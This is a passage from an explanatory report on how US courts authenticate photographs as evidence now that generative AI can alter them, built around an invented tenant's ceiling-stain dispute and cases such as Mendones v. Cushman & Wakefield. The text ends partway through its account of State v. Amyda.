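# Authenticating photographs as evidence when AI can edit them

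## What a photograph proves and what AI editing changes

Photographic evidence is any photograph that a party offers to prove a fact in a dispute, whether to a court, an insurer or an online shop's refund desk. Most of these photographs show ordinary things, such as a dented car, a bruise or a leaking pipe. A photograph helps only if it is what the party says it is, and showing this is called authentication. Lawyers call the party offering the photograph the proponent and the party resisting it the opponent. Generative AI, software that makes or alters images on instruction, has made authentication harder because almost anyone can now change a real photograph in seconds and leave it looking untouched.

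In an invented example, a tenant notices a brown stain on the bedroom ceiling, photographs it with a phone and sends the picture to the landlord through a messaging app. Weeks later the landlord has the ceiling repainted. The tenant sues for a reduction in rent and offers the photograph, which shows a stain about a metre across. The landlord admits there was a mark but says it was the size of a hand and that the tenant used AI to enlarge it in the picture. The painter does not remember the mark, and nobody else saw the ceiling. The tenant still has the phone. This report calls the picture the ceiling photograph.

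### Two theories for admitting a photograph

US courts admit photographs on two theories. Under the older one, "pictorial testimony", a witness who saw the scene says that the picture shows it fairly, and the picture becomes part of that witness's account. New York State Courts' *9.13 Photographs*, a guide to the state's evidence law, gives the standard as a "fair and accurate representation" of what the photograph purports to show. The witness need not have taken the picture. Michigan Courts' *6.13 Photographic Evidence* describes a case in which it was enough for a victim to confirm that a photograph showed the victim's bruises as they were at the time, without testimony from the photographer. A Virginia appeals court restated the same rule in *Saunders v. Commonwealth* (1986). The tenant could meet this test by testifying that the photograph shows how the ceiling looked.

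Pictorial testimony fails where nobody saw the scene. The textbook chapter *§ 27.02 Photographs* gives X-rays and surveillance pictures as examples, and explains that courts developed the "silent witness" theory for them. Under this theory, the proponent proves that a reliable process made the picture, which then counts as evidence in its own right. For a cash machine's camera, a bank employee might explain how the camera records and how the bank stores the images. Virginia's Supreme Court adopted the theory in *Ferguson v. Commonwealth* (1972), following the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who reasoned that a court may have good grounds to receive a picture even if nobody can swear to having seen what it shows. California's Supreme Court, in *People v. Bowley*, likewise distinguished photographs that only help a witness explain testimony from photographs that are evidence in themselves.

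The two theories rely on different things, and AI editing makes both less reliable. Pictorial testimony depends on a witness's honesty and memory. If the tenant doubled the stain and then swears the photo is accurate, the court is protected by cross-examination and the threat of punishment for perjury. An honest witness can also miss a small change that someone else made. The silent witness theory depends on how the photo was taken and handled before it reached court, so an unexplained step weakens the photo's authentication.

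Sometimes a proponent can satisfy neither theory. In *People v. Price*, a robbery case, prosecutors offered a picture of a weapon from an internet profile. According to New York State Courts, no witness could say that the picture fairly showed the scene or that nobody had altered it, and the prosecutors failed to tie the profile to the defendant. New York's highest court held that the prosecutors had not authenticated the picture.

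How much a proponent has to prove also depends on what they claim. In a California murder case, *People v. Walker*, the defence objected that nobody had shown that the guns in some photographs were real. The appeals court upheld the photographs' admission as "gun photos found on defendant's phone" because the prosecution had claimed nothing more. Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, defends this narrow reading, under which a court tests only the claim the proponent makes. By Johnson's account, most courts demand support for every fact on which the picture's relevance depends, including its accuracy. The difference matters for the tenant because proving that the ceiling photograph came from the tenant's phone is easy but doesn't show how big the stain was.

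### Admission, weight and the file

Admissibility is whether the court may consider an item at all, and weight is how much the item counts once admitted. In Michigan courts, the judge decides whether there is sufficient reason to believe that the item is what the proponent claims. If the item is admitted, the factfinder (the jury, or a judge sitting without one) decides whether it is genuine.

US judges usually apply a sufficiency standard, which requires enough evidence for a reasonable factfinder to find the item genuine. Johnson, citing a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, notes that the judge does not weigh credibility under this standard. The preponderance standard is stricter because the judge must personally conclude that the item is more likely than not genuine. The tenant's testimony would normally meet the sufficiency standard even if the judge had doubts. Under the preponderance standard,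 the judge would have to weigh it against the landlord's account and decide which to believe.

Much of the argument over a digital picture is about its file. The native file is the one the camera or phone first stored, before any export, upload or screenshot. Metadata is information stored with the image about how it was made, such as the device, the time and the software. A hash value is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes; GW Law's *Glossary of Common E-Discovery Terms* likens it to a digital fingerprint. Matching hash values are good evidence that a file stayed the same between two dates, but they don't show whether it was authentic on the earlier date. For that, a court may look to the chain of custody, the record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it.

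The ceiling photograph exists in at least two versions. The tenant's phone has the native file, and the landlord has a copy sent through a messaging app, which compressed it and stripped most of its metadata. The two look the same on a screen but have different hash values, even though nobody has tampered with either. A hash mismatch therefore proves little until someone explains which versions were compared.

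### Four things people mean by an "AI photograph"

Software produces a wholly generated image from a typed description, without a camera, so it can show a ceiling that never existed. An AI edit changes part of a real photograph, for instance by adding or removing an object. This is what the landlord accuses the tenant of doing. Either kind of image becomes a deepfake when somebody presents it as genuine, and the term also covers video and sound recordings.

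Enhancement is processing meant to make existing content easier to see, such as sharpening or enlarging. If the tenant brightens the picture so that the judge can see the edge of the stain, that is enhancement, and a witness can explain it. Edits made with generative AI are harder to classify as enhancement because the software may fill a blurred area with plausible detail that the camera never recorded.

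Phones process photographs automatically, without the user asking. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Toronto and Samsung, describes how a dedicated processor removes noise, reconstructs full colour from the sensor's readings, corrects the white balance, adjusts tones, sharpens the picture, and enlarges it if the user has zoomed. Conventional versions of these steps shift colours and tones without inventing objects or letters, but newer AI versions, trained to produce pictures that look good, can invent such details. In the paper's example of AI zoom on a number plate, the letters R and M became A and N, and an 8 came to look like a B. In a picture of a face, the gaze and the shape of the mouth changed. AI processing of a dark scene made a QR code look better but left it unreadable.

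Masud and colleagues consider most such invention harmless because it only makes edges and textures crisper, but they see more danger at high zoom and in poor light. The tenant took the ceiling photograph in the evening, so AI may well have altered it before the tenant saw it. That processing might have sharpened the stain's edge or changed its texture, but it is hard to see how it could have turned a hand-sized mark into a metre-wide one. AI has altered a growing number of honest photographs, so anyone who wants to challenge a photograph usefully has to explain what changed and whether the change bears on the disputed fact.

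### From the darkroom to the text prompt

People forged photographs long before computers. Darkroom workers retouched negatives and combined several into one print, and an opposing party who suspected forgery could ask for the negative and cross-examine the witness. Photoshop renewed concern about forgery, and lawyers published a series of articles arguing that digital photographs were too easy to manipulate. *Authentication of Digital Photographs Under the "Pictorial Testimony" Theory*, a reply in the *Florida Bar Journal*, pointed out that software could not alter a picture without human help and that a witness still had to vouch for the picture in court. The response to the concern was to keep the old test and rely on the witness.

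That answer still describes how a court would receive the ceiling photograph. But it relied partly on a practical barrier that has since weakened. A convincing forgery used to take skill and hours of work, and few people would go to that trouble over a rent dispute. Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator interviewed in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), observes that courts have always dealt with forged evidence, and that generative AI has made it easier and faster to produce and potentially more sophisticated.

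Editing a picture with AI now costs almost nothing. Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* includes models priced at $5 and $167 per thousand images, or about half a cent and 17 cents each. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports times as short as six seconds per image at the low quality setting, and puts use of the company's image tools at 4 billion images a week.

Editing a photograph also takes less skill now. Adobe's *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly* (2026) announced a feature in March that lets users draw on the part of a photograph they want to change and type what should appear there. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* describes bringing similar editing to OneDrive, where many people already store their photographs. The same tool could be used to tidy up a holiday picture or to remove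 evidence from a photograph of an accident.

The most important advance for evidence is that AI edits now preserve more of the original scene. Earlier generators tended to disturb faces and backgrounds while changing something else. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that OpenAI's September model preserved the likeness of people and pets much better. PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI's New Image Model on Real Photos* (2026) tested the same model on four real photographs, with one written instruction for each and no manual cleanup. In one test, the model covered a red-rock mountain landscape in snow and kept the ridge lines, wooden fence and cabins in place. The reviewer estimated that this edit would have taken a skilled compositor hours.

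The model does this by redrawing the whole frame. PhotoWorkout warns that even if the picture looks faithful at normal size, fine textures and small lettering differ from the source when a viewer zooms in. Other tools change only part of the image. On 19 November 2026, the image company Ideogram released a model that accepts a mask, an outline of the area to alter. The company advertises edits that leave the rest of the image untouched at resolutions up to 4K. A judge looking at a screen could hardly tell the two methods apart, but they pose different problems for a forensic examiner. A redrawn picture may contain none of the camera's original pixels, while a masked edit can leave nearly all of them in place around a false patch.

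An edit can falsify the one detail in dispute and leave the rest of a photograph accurate. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of fakes that circulated in public, includes a photograph that, according to the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, someone submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. Two parked vehicles in the original were missing from the submitted version, but most of the scene was unchanged. An inspector who checked the location would have found it correct. The ceiling photograph has the same weakness. The light fitting and curtain rail can be real, and anyone who knows the room will recognise it, but the dispute is only about the size of a brown patch.

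Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) point out in *Can You Trust What You See?* that research on deepfakes has mostly concerned faces and voices, whereas civil claims often depend on photographs of a crack, a stain or a leak. They cite press reports of customers who allegedly sought refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods, and of platforms that could not tell whether AI had made the images.

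### Accepting a fake and rejecting a genuine image

Any method of checking photographs can accept a fake or reject a genuine image. Making a given check stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. A detector, for example, is software that scores how likely an image is to be AI-made or AI-edited, and someone has to choose the threshold at which an image counts as fake. Lowering that threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine images. Only a check that is better at telling fakes from genuine images can reduce both errors at once.

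Detection tools vary widely in how many fakes they catch and how many genuine photographs they wrongly flag. In tests by Yu and colleagues, one detector caught two thirds of the fakes but also flagged half of the genuine photographs, while another flagged under 2% of the genuine ones but missed more than three quarters of the fakes. The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested on evidence photographs never rejected a real picture, but they missed most of the fakes from generators whose images are harder to detect, so a landlord would learn very little from such a model's verdict that a photograph is genuine.

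Those who write legal rules face the same choice without a numerical score. A court could require an expert report for every phone picture, which would stop some forgeries but also exclude genuine photographs from tenants who cannot pay an expert. In the ceiling case, accepting a fake would cost the landlord rent that the tenant owes, and rejecting a genuine picture would deprive the tenant of the only record of the stain. In a criminal trial, either error can lead to an innocent person's conviction, because a fake may incriminate the defendant and a genuine picture may provide an alibi.

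These errors are hard to count. Successful deepfakes go undetected, as Hazlett told Mach, so reported cases give little idea of how many have been accepted as real. Wrongly rejected photographs are also hard to count, because the losing party seldom gets a later chance to prove that the picture was real. The landlord's accusation is easy to make, and it sounds more plausible as editing tools improve, whether or not the tenant used one.

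## The legal test for admitting a photograph

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in US federal courts. A rent dispute would normally go to a state court, but many states have modelled their rules on the federal ones, so the federal procedure is a fair guide to what the tenant would face. (Small-claims courts often relax it.)

Getting a photograph before a jury usually takes a minute or two. The tenant's lawyer hands the tenant the picture and asks what it is, how the tenant knows, and whether it fairly shows the ceiling as it looked that evening. The lawyer then offers it into evidence. The landlord's lawyer can object and ask to question the tenant about the picture before the judge rules. If the judge admits it, the jury sees it and both sides argue about how much it proves.

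### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

Rule 901(a) applies the sufficiency standard to authentication, so the tenant has to offer enough evidence to support a finding that the photograph is genuine. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites *Huddleston v. United States* (1988) for the principle that, under this sufficiency standard, the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably make that finding.

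Judges apply a stricter standard to other questions about evidence. Rule 104(a) leaves it to the judge to decide whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege applies and whether an item is admissible. The rule's text sets no standard of proof, but the Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the judge must use the preponderance standard, which means more likely than not. Suppose the tenant also calls a surveyor to say how large a stain this kind of leak would leave. The judge alone decides, by that standard, whether the surveyor has the necessary expertise, whereas the jury decides whether the photograph is genuine once the tenant has met the sufficiency standard.

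Rule 104(b) explains the difference. It covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true, which lawyers call conditional relevance. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead*, quotes the rule drafters' 1972 example: a letter offered as Y's admission has no probative value unless Y wrote or authorised it. Similarly, a photograph of somebody else's ceiling proves nothing about the tenant's. Jurors can follow this reasoning without help and can be expected to ignore a picture they decide is not genuine. The judge therefore screens out only items that no reasonable jury could accept as genuine. The rule also lets the judge admit an item first and hear the supporting proof later in the trial.

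### Testimony from a witness with knowledge

Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient proof. For photographs, lawyers most often use Rule 901(b)(1), under which a witness with knowledge testifies that the item is what the proponent claims. This is the federal form of pictorial testimony, and the tenant's sworn statement that the stain looked as it does in the photograph is enough.

Cross-examination can expose a liar, but it does much less when the witness is honest and the picture is false. For example, the tenant's flatmate, hoping to help, might use an AI tool to spread the stain in the picture on the tenant's phone, save the result over the original and never mention it. Months later, the tenant recognises the light fitting and the curtain rail, remembers an ugly brown stain and sincerely swears that the photograph is accurate. By then the tenant may have looked at the altered picture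 so often that it has replaced the memory of the ceiling. The judge would have sufficient evidence and admit the picture, and cross-examination would not expose a lie because the tenant believes the testimony.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the advisory committee's reporter, raised the same weakness at its May 2026 meeting. According to the minutes attached to the report by Judge Furman, the committee's chair, Capra said that even after a credible charge of fabrication, a proponent could get a video to the jury with a witness who "recognizes" the people in it. Furman agreed and added that such testimony would not help jurors tell whether the video was fake. Capra also mentioned a federal court in Virginia that had accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient despite a credible deepfake challenge.

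The tenant would recognise the bedroom at once but may not remember the stain's width to within half a metre. Rule 901(b)(1) doesn't require anyone to check whether the tenant remembers the width before the court admits the photograph.

### Distinctive characteristics

A proponent with no suitable witness can use Rule 901(b)(4), which allows an item to be authenticated by its appearance, contents and other distinctive characteristics, taken together with the circumstances. For the ceiling photograph, these would include the recognisable light fitting, the other pictures from the same evening that surround it in the phone's gallery, and the message in which the tenant sent it. A reply from the landlord such as "I'll get someone to look at that" would help a good deal.

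Most of this evidence links the picture to a room and a date but doesn't show how big the stain was. The landlord's reply is the exception. If the landlord knew the ceiling and replied to a picture of a metre-wide stain without disputing it, a jury could fairly infer that the stain was about that size. The circumstances can also count against a picture. When the US Department of Justice's representative asked at the May meeting how anyone could show that an undetectable fake was fake, Capra suggested checking which device it came from and whether it was found with other, genuine items.

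### Proof that a process gives an accurate result

Rule 901(b)(9) allows a proponent to authenticate an item by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that the process gives an accurate result. It suits pictures that rely on the silent witness theory, such as surveillance camera images. The tenant could also use it by describing how the phone takes and stores pictures. A court might even take judicial notice (accept without proof) that phone cameras generally work.

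Two gaps would remain. Automatic AI processing makes it harder to show that a picture taken in poor light is "accurate". And a description of the camera covers only what happened until the phone saved the file, so it would not cover the flatmate's later edit.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, studies how this rule works in practice. A search of the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis for federal opinions between 1 January 2020 and 1 April 2026 that dealt with authentication under the rule found only nineteen, twelve civil and seven criminal. Sixteen came from trial courts and three from appeals courts. In twelve of the nineteen, the court held the evidence admissible or potentially admissible.

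Proponents had used the rule to authenticate their evidence in only two of the nineteen cases. The opponent cited it in eight, often to argue that the proponent should have relied on it, and the court named it as a suitable method in ten (the groups overlap slightly). In ten of the seventeen cases where the proponent had not relied on the rule, the evidence was still admissible or potentially admissible. Thirteen of the nineteen opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge.

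Nearly all the evidence came from fairly complex electronics, such as phones, computers and GPS units. Four cases involved pictures of information on a device, including screenshots and a phone video of a laundromat's surveillance footage. Another case, about Google Earth screenshots of a plaintiff's roof, resembles that of the ceiling photograph. The Louisiana federal court relied on an earlier appeals court opinion that a proponent would have to establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy". That is much harder than showing that the screenshots came from Google Earth, and the essay treats it as a sign that the rule confuses whether an item is authentic with whether its contents are reliable.

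Nineteen opinions are a small sample, and judges seldom write about evidence that nobody contests, so the study can't show how often lawyers use the rule without objection, as the essay acknowledges. It does suggest that Rule 901(b)(9) would help the tenant little, and that the landlord might use it to demand proof that the phone's camera was accurate. In several of the cases, courts rejected such arguments because a knowledgeable witness was enough.

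The essay responds to Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar who wants the rule repealed. He argues that the rule validates a system, while every other example in Rule 901(b) authenticates a particular item, and that a system's validity deserves a stricter test. The essay agrees that the rule is in the wrong place but recommends keeping it for now, because it is sometimes the only check on the accuracy of digital evidence that a lay witness presents, and because proposed Rule 707, on AI output offered without an expert, would not cover ordinary computer data.

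### Certificates in place of live witnesses

Rule 902 lists items that are self-authenticating, which means the proponent need not call a witness to authenticate them. Three of its paragraphs are relevant to digital photographs, and each requires a signed certificate.

| Rule | What the certificate states | Use for the ceiling photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 902(11) | An organisation made and kept the record as a regular part of its activity | None for the tenant's own snapshot, but a plumbing firm could certify a picture from its job file |
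| 902(13) | An electronic process or system produced the record and gives accurate results | A technician could certify the phone's log of when it saved the file |
| 902(14) | Copied data match the source, usually because their hash values match | A technician could certify that the court's copy is identical to the file on the phone |

The tenant could benefit most from Rule 902(14), which would end any argument that the lawyer's office or the messaging app had changed the picture. But the certificate would still be true if the flatmate had edited the file before the technician copied it. Rule 902(13) has a similar limit, since under its official note, as Furman recounts, the opponent can still object that the information itself is unreliable.

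Certificates are meant to save the expense of calling a witness. Before 2000, a party offering business records generally had to call a live witness to vouch for them, according to a memorandum for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The party can now offer a certificate instead, but must give written notice before trial and let the other side inspect both the record and the certificate.

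A federal appeals court enforced that bargain in *United States v. Wood* (2024). Prosecutors had to prove the defendant's tribal membership, but they produced their certificate only after jury selection. The underlying record was typewritten except for a handwritten enrolment date, and carried three different dates. The court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that a live witness could have explained when and how the record was made, and that notice is meant to let the opponent investigate such things in advance. On receiving notice, the landlord could ask for access to the tenant's phone.

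Courts also reject certificates that contain too little information, as cases in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* show. A Mississippi federal court refused to treat a delivery truck's tracking data as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. A New York federal court declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale based on a certificate that did not establish their origins or reliability.

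### Originals and copies

Rule 1002 requires the original of a photograph to prove what the photograph contains. For film, Rule 1001 counts both the negative and any print from it as originals. For electronic data, it counts any printout or screen display that accurately reflects the data. A print of the tenant's native file and the picture on the phone's screen are therefore both originals.

The rule matters less for ordinary snapshots than its wording suggests. Its drafters noted in 1972 that a witness normally uses a photograph to illustrate testimony, in which case the party offering it is not trying to prove the photograph's contents. The rule matters more under the silent witness theory, where the photograph is itself the proof.

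Under Rule 1003, a duplicate is admissible on the same terms as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair. The version the landlord received through the messaging app is probably a duplicate.

Under these exceptions, a reasoned challenge from the landlord might persuade the judge to require the native file, and comparing the two versions could settle the case. If the tenant enlarged the stain only in the copy sent to the landlord, the phone would still hold the picture with the small stain. But if someone saved the edit over the native file, as the flatmate did, the tenant could produce that file as the rule requires and the court would learn nothing from it. If the original is lost, Rule 1004 generally allows other evidence of its contents unless the proponent lost or destroyed it in bad faith.

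### Exclusion under Rule 403

A judge can exclude even an authenticated photograph under Rule 403 if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. Lawyers often invoke the rule against gruesome pictures. It offers the landlord little help, because a picture of the stain bears directly on the main issue and is not inflammatory. When judges weigh an item's value, they generally assume the jury will believe it, so a suspicion that the picture is false is not in itself a reason to exclude it under Rule 403.

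The rule may hinder the landlord more than the tenant. The landlord might want to show the jury how quickly an AI tool can enlarge a stain in another photograph. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a similar demonstration, of how easily a person can fake a text message, because the defence had not tried to connect it to the messages in the case. Furman's report cites the ruling as a safeguard against the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake because fakes are known to exist. To have the demonstration admitted, the landlord would need specific evidence connecting it to the tenant's photograph, such as an editing app on the tenant's phone with a record of use that evening.

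### The proposed amendments to Rule 104

In May 2026 the advisory committee voted unanimously to recommend amendments to Rules 104(a) and 104(b) for public comment. Rule 104(a) would state the preponderance standard, which currently comes from the *Bourjaily* decision rather than the rule's text. Rule 104(b) would replace the concept of conditional relevance with a single test for all questions of relevance. The judge would decide whether a jury could reasonably find that the evidence makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The judge could consider the item itself, other evidence, and common knowledge and experience.

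The case for the change comes largely from Ronald Allen, a law professor who argued in 1992 that all relevance is conditional. Allen told the May meeting that jurors in Iowa already know nitrogen fertiliser is dangerous, so a lawyer there need not prove it, while a lawyer in New York would have to. The fertiliser is relevant for the same reason in both places, but the jurors learn of the danger from different sources. In the ceiling case, jurors know roughly how wide a light fitting is and can judge the stain against it without a witness to explain. The committee had also found courts applying the lenient standard of Rule 104(b) to questions that belonged under Rule 104(a). One member was unconvinced and said there was no real problem for the amendment to fix.

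The judiciary's Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committees, approved publication in June. The August draft, as Berman reproduces it, differs from the May version only in trivial wording. The comment period opened on 14 August 2026 and runs until 15 February 2027, according to U.S. Courts (2026), so the amendments were still proposals in early December. Furman told the May meeting that a rule published in summer 2026 could not take effect before 1 December 2028.

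The amendments would barely change the test for admitting photographs. Amended Rule 104(a) would apply the preponderance standard "unless these rules provide otherwise", and the accompanying note lists Rule 901 among the rules that require less proof. The note also describes the new wording for relevance, "could reasonably find", as equivalent to the old wording. The tenant would offer the ceiling photograph with the same testimony as before, under the same test.

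### The argument over a low threshold

The note to the Rule 104 amendments justifies the lower standard by saying that jurors are as well placed as the judge to decide the question and that there is little or no risk of misleading them. Those reasons are reasonable for a letter whose authorship is disputed. They apply much less clearly to an AI-edited photograph, and the same committee has doubts. It has drafted Rule 901(c), which would require the judge to apply the preponderance standard once an opponent produced actual evidence of AI fabrication. However, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rules project.

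The most practical reason for keeping the threshold low is that parties offer enormous numbers of genuine photographs, and requiring each proponent to disprove fabrication would burden all of them to catch a few forgers. The Department of Justice's representative warned that even the draft rule might encourage fabrication claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. Tenants who cannot afford an expert would be even worse off.

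Defenders of the present rules also point out that a photograph can still be challenged after it is admitted. The landlord can cross-examine the tenant, call an expert and argue that the picture is false, and anyone who knowingly offers a fake risks prosecution. Judges also report few disputes. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge. This is good evidence that few lawyers are raising the issue in federal court, but much weaker evidence of how many fakes go undetected.

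Furman argued at the May meeting that AI fabrications differ from older forgeries because they are very easy to make, they are very hard to detect, and a picture or recording can have an outsized effect on a jury. Capra added that even the companies that build AI tools have found no reliable way to detect their output. The case for a low threshold is weakest here, because if Furman and Capra are right, jurors cannot spot a fabrication by looking at it, and cross-examination will not help them when the witness is honest.

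However, as the Department of Justice's representative also argued, a stricter test would not make judges any better at spotting fakes. Capra replied that judges see many cases and would gain experience, while jurors serve once. That may be true, but a judge applying the preponderance standard to the ceiling photograph would learn little from looking at the stain. The decision would depend on the surrounding evidence: the native file, the date of the message, the landlord's reply, and whether anyone else had used the phone. A higher threshold would therefore help mainly by pushing the tenant to produce that evidence before the jury saw the picture. It would also disadvantage tenants who had honestly lost the evidence.

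The choice of threshold also matters less when there is no jury, as in many rent disputes. A judge who admits the ceiling photograph under the sufficiency standard must still decide at the end of the case whether the stain was more likely than not a metre wide.

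## Court cases on fabricated images and on false claims of fabrication

Courts face both fabricated evidence offered as genuine and genuine evidence challenged as fake. US judges have written few opinions on either problem since AI tools became common, and the best-known disputes concern video. The same rules of evidence govern photographs, so the reasoning in those disputes applies to them too.

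### The exhibits in Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued their former property manager, Cushman & Wakefield, in a California state court in what Frank on Fraud's *Deepfake Fraud Testimony Caught In Court By Judge* calls a tenant dispute. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the plaintiffs represented themselves, though some press accounts blame lawyers for what followed. In March 2025 the plaintiffs moved for summary judgment, asking to win without a trial, and attached photographs, videos of witnesses and screenshots of messages.

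The judge, Victoria Kolakowski, grew suspicious while reviewing the exhibits. Two of the videos purported to show a witness named Geri Haas, but her face showed no expression and the footage looped. A third video of Haas, which the judge could compare with the other two, looked like a recording of a real conversation. At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or could not be contacted. In July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath and to explain why she should not end their case.

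She found five of the exhibits false or altered, for reasons that Berman and the legal news site eDiscovery Today quote at length.

| Exhibit | What the plaintiffs offered it as | Why the judge rejected it | Her finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A and 6C | Video statements by Geri Haas | Monotone speech, missing pauses, lips out of step with the words, and a face and voice unlike those in the genuine-looking video | AI-generated |
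| 7 | Pictures from a Ring doorbell camera | A man in colour against a black-and-white background, with different lighting and sharpness | Materially altered |
| 35 and 40 | Instagram messages and a Zoom group chat | The same menu bar in both, and odd fonts and spacing in one | AI-generated, or at least materially altered |

She reached these findings by closely examining and comparing the exhibits and testing the plaintiffs' explanations, without a forensic expert's report. The same approach could work in the ceiling case if there were a second picture, such as a letting agent's inspection photo from the same month. A judge would learn more about the stain from that photo than from a long look at the tenant's picture.

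The judge also relied on a mismatch between one video, exhibit 6A, and the phone that had supposedly recorded it. Maridol Mendones conceded that the Haas videos involved AI but blamed Haas for supplying them. According to the metadata, the rear camera of an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had captured the exhibit. The judge pointed out that Apple's own AI features require iOS 18 and a much newer phone, and concluded that the explanation was unbelievable.

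That step in the reasoning is weaker than it looks, because anyone can generate an AI video on a website and copy it to an old phone. The metadata was also doubtful. The judge noticed entries that metadata doesn't normally contain, such as a copyright claim, and suspected that somebody with editing access had added them later. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that a phone's camera cannot record a person who doesn't exist, so the account of a straightforward recording had to be false.

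Berman compares the ruling with *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center* (2021), a harassment case from before generative AI was widely available. The plaintiff offered an image of a harassing text message, supposedly from her iPhone 5. The defence's forensic expert showed that the phone's operating system could not have displayed the emoji in the image. This is stronger proof than the mismatch in Mendones because the impossible detail was in the exhibit itself. The landlord would have similar proof if the ceiling photograph had a resolution that the tenant's phone camera cannot produce.

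Judge Kolakowski remained suspicious of four more exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Frank on Fraud counts nine pieces of fake evidence, but that is the number she suspected. The four unresolved exhibits may be genuine or may be more convincing fakes than the ones she identified.

### Why the judge dismissed the case

The judge considered several penalties. She thought a fine was too light because fabricated evidence did more damage than the AI-invented court decisions that litigants had cited in earlier cases. It harmed both public confidence and overworked courts, which now have to check whether exhibits are real. She rejected a referral to prosecutors as "simultaneously too severe and not sufficiently remedial". Her second objection makes sense because a prosecution would have punished the plaintiffs without ending their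 lawsuit.

The judge rejected the mildest option, excluding the false exhibits, because she expected that other fakes might slip past the court and the opposing side, which would make exclusion "effectively toothless". If exclusion is the only penalty, a dishonest party risks nothing by submitting several fakes, because each one either helps the party's case or is excluded. A court that cannot check every exhibit therefore has to punish even a single detected fake with more than exclusion.

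On 9 September 2025 she therefore dismissed the case with prejudice as a terminating sanction, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. They had contested her tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing. They later asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI fabrication without proving it, and she refused in November.

Dismissing a case also defeats any part of the claim that was true. If the tenant's stain really was the size of a hand and justified a small rent reduction, a tenant who used AI to enlarge it in the photograph would lose that reduction too. Judge Kolakowski considered this kind of result proportionate after such a serious breach of trust, and a lighter penalty probably would not have addressed her worry about undetected fakes.

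Unlike admission, the penalty also depends on what the party offering the evidence knew. Judge Kolakowski ended the case because the plaintiffs had intentionally submitted false evidence. If an honest tenant offered a picture that a flatmate had secretly edited, the court should exclude the picture but not dismiss the lawsuit. In *Rossbach*, the trial judge dismissed the case and ordered the plaintiff and her lawyer to pay costs. The appeals court upheld the dismissal but set aside the order against the lawyer because the judge had not clearly found that the lawyer acted in bad faith.

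### An indictment based on a fabricated recording

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more worrying case in a federal court in Texas. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to produce criminal charges. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case, and the docket contains no explanation. The fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

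Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but the case is relevant because the material travelled so far before anyone exposed it. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination caught the fake, and no judge ruled on its authenticity. The federal committee on evidence rules learned of the case only because one judge mentioned it in a survey response.

The authentication rules could not have screened out the recording before the charges, because the Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to grand jury proceedings. A federal grand jury hears the prosecution's side and decides whether there is probable cause to indict someone. Even at a trial, the informant could have sworn that the recording was accurate, and that testimony would normally have met the sufficiency standard. Cross-examination might have undermined the informant's testimony,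 but a defendant can spend months under indictment before a trial begins.

The investigators were better able than most people to question the material, since they could have asked for the device and checked the informant's story against other records. The landlord has no such powers outside a lawsuit. Mendones and the Texas case also suggest that whether a fake succeeds depends heavily on who first looks at it and whether that person wants it to be true, since Judge Kolakowski had no stake in the videos she reviewed in Mendones.

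### State v. Amyda

The leading recent ruling on false claims of fabrication came from the Iowa Supreme Court on 9 October 2026. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing and her own body, and she identified the man as Max Amyda, partly from a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history.

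Before trial, Amyda's lawyer asked the judge to exclude the video, arguing that nobody who had witnessed the events or knew how the recording was made could vouch for it. The lawyer also argued that the prosecution had only a copy, and that its authenticity was open to question because AI can produce convincing fabrications. The judge admitted the video, a jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

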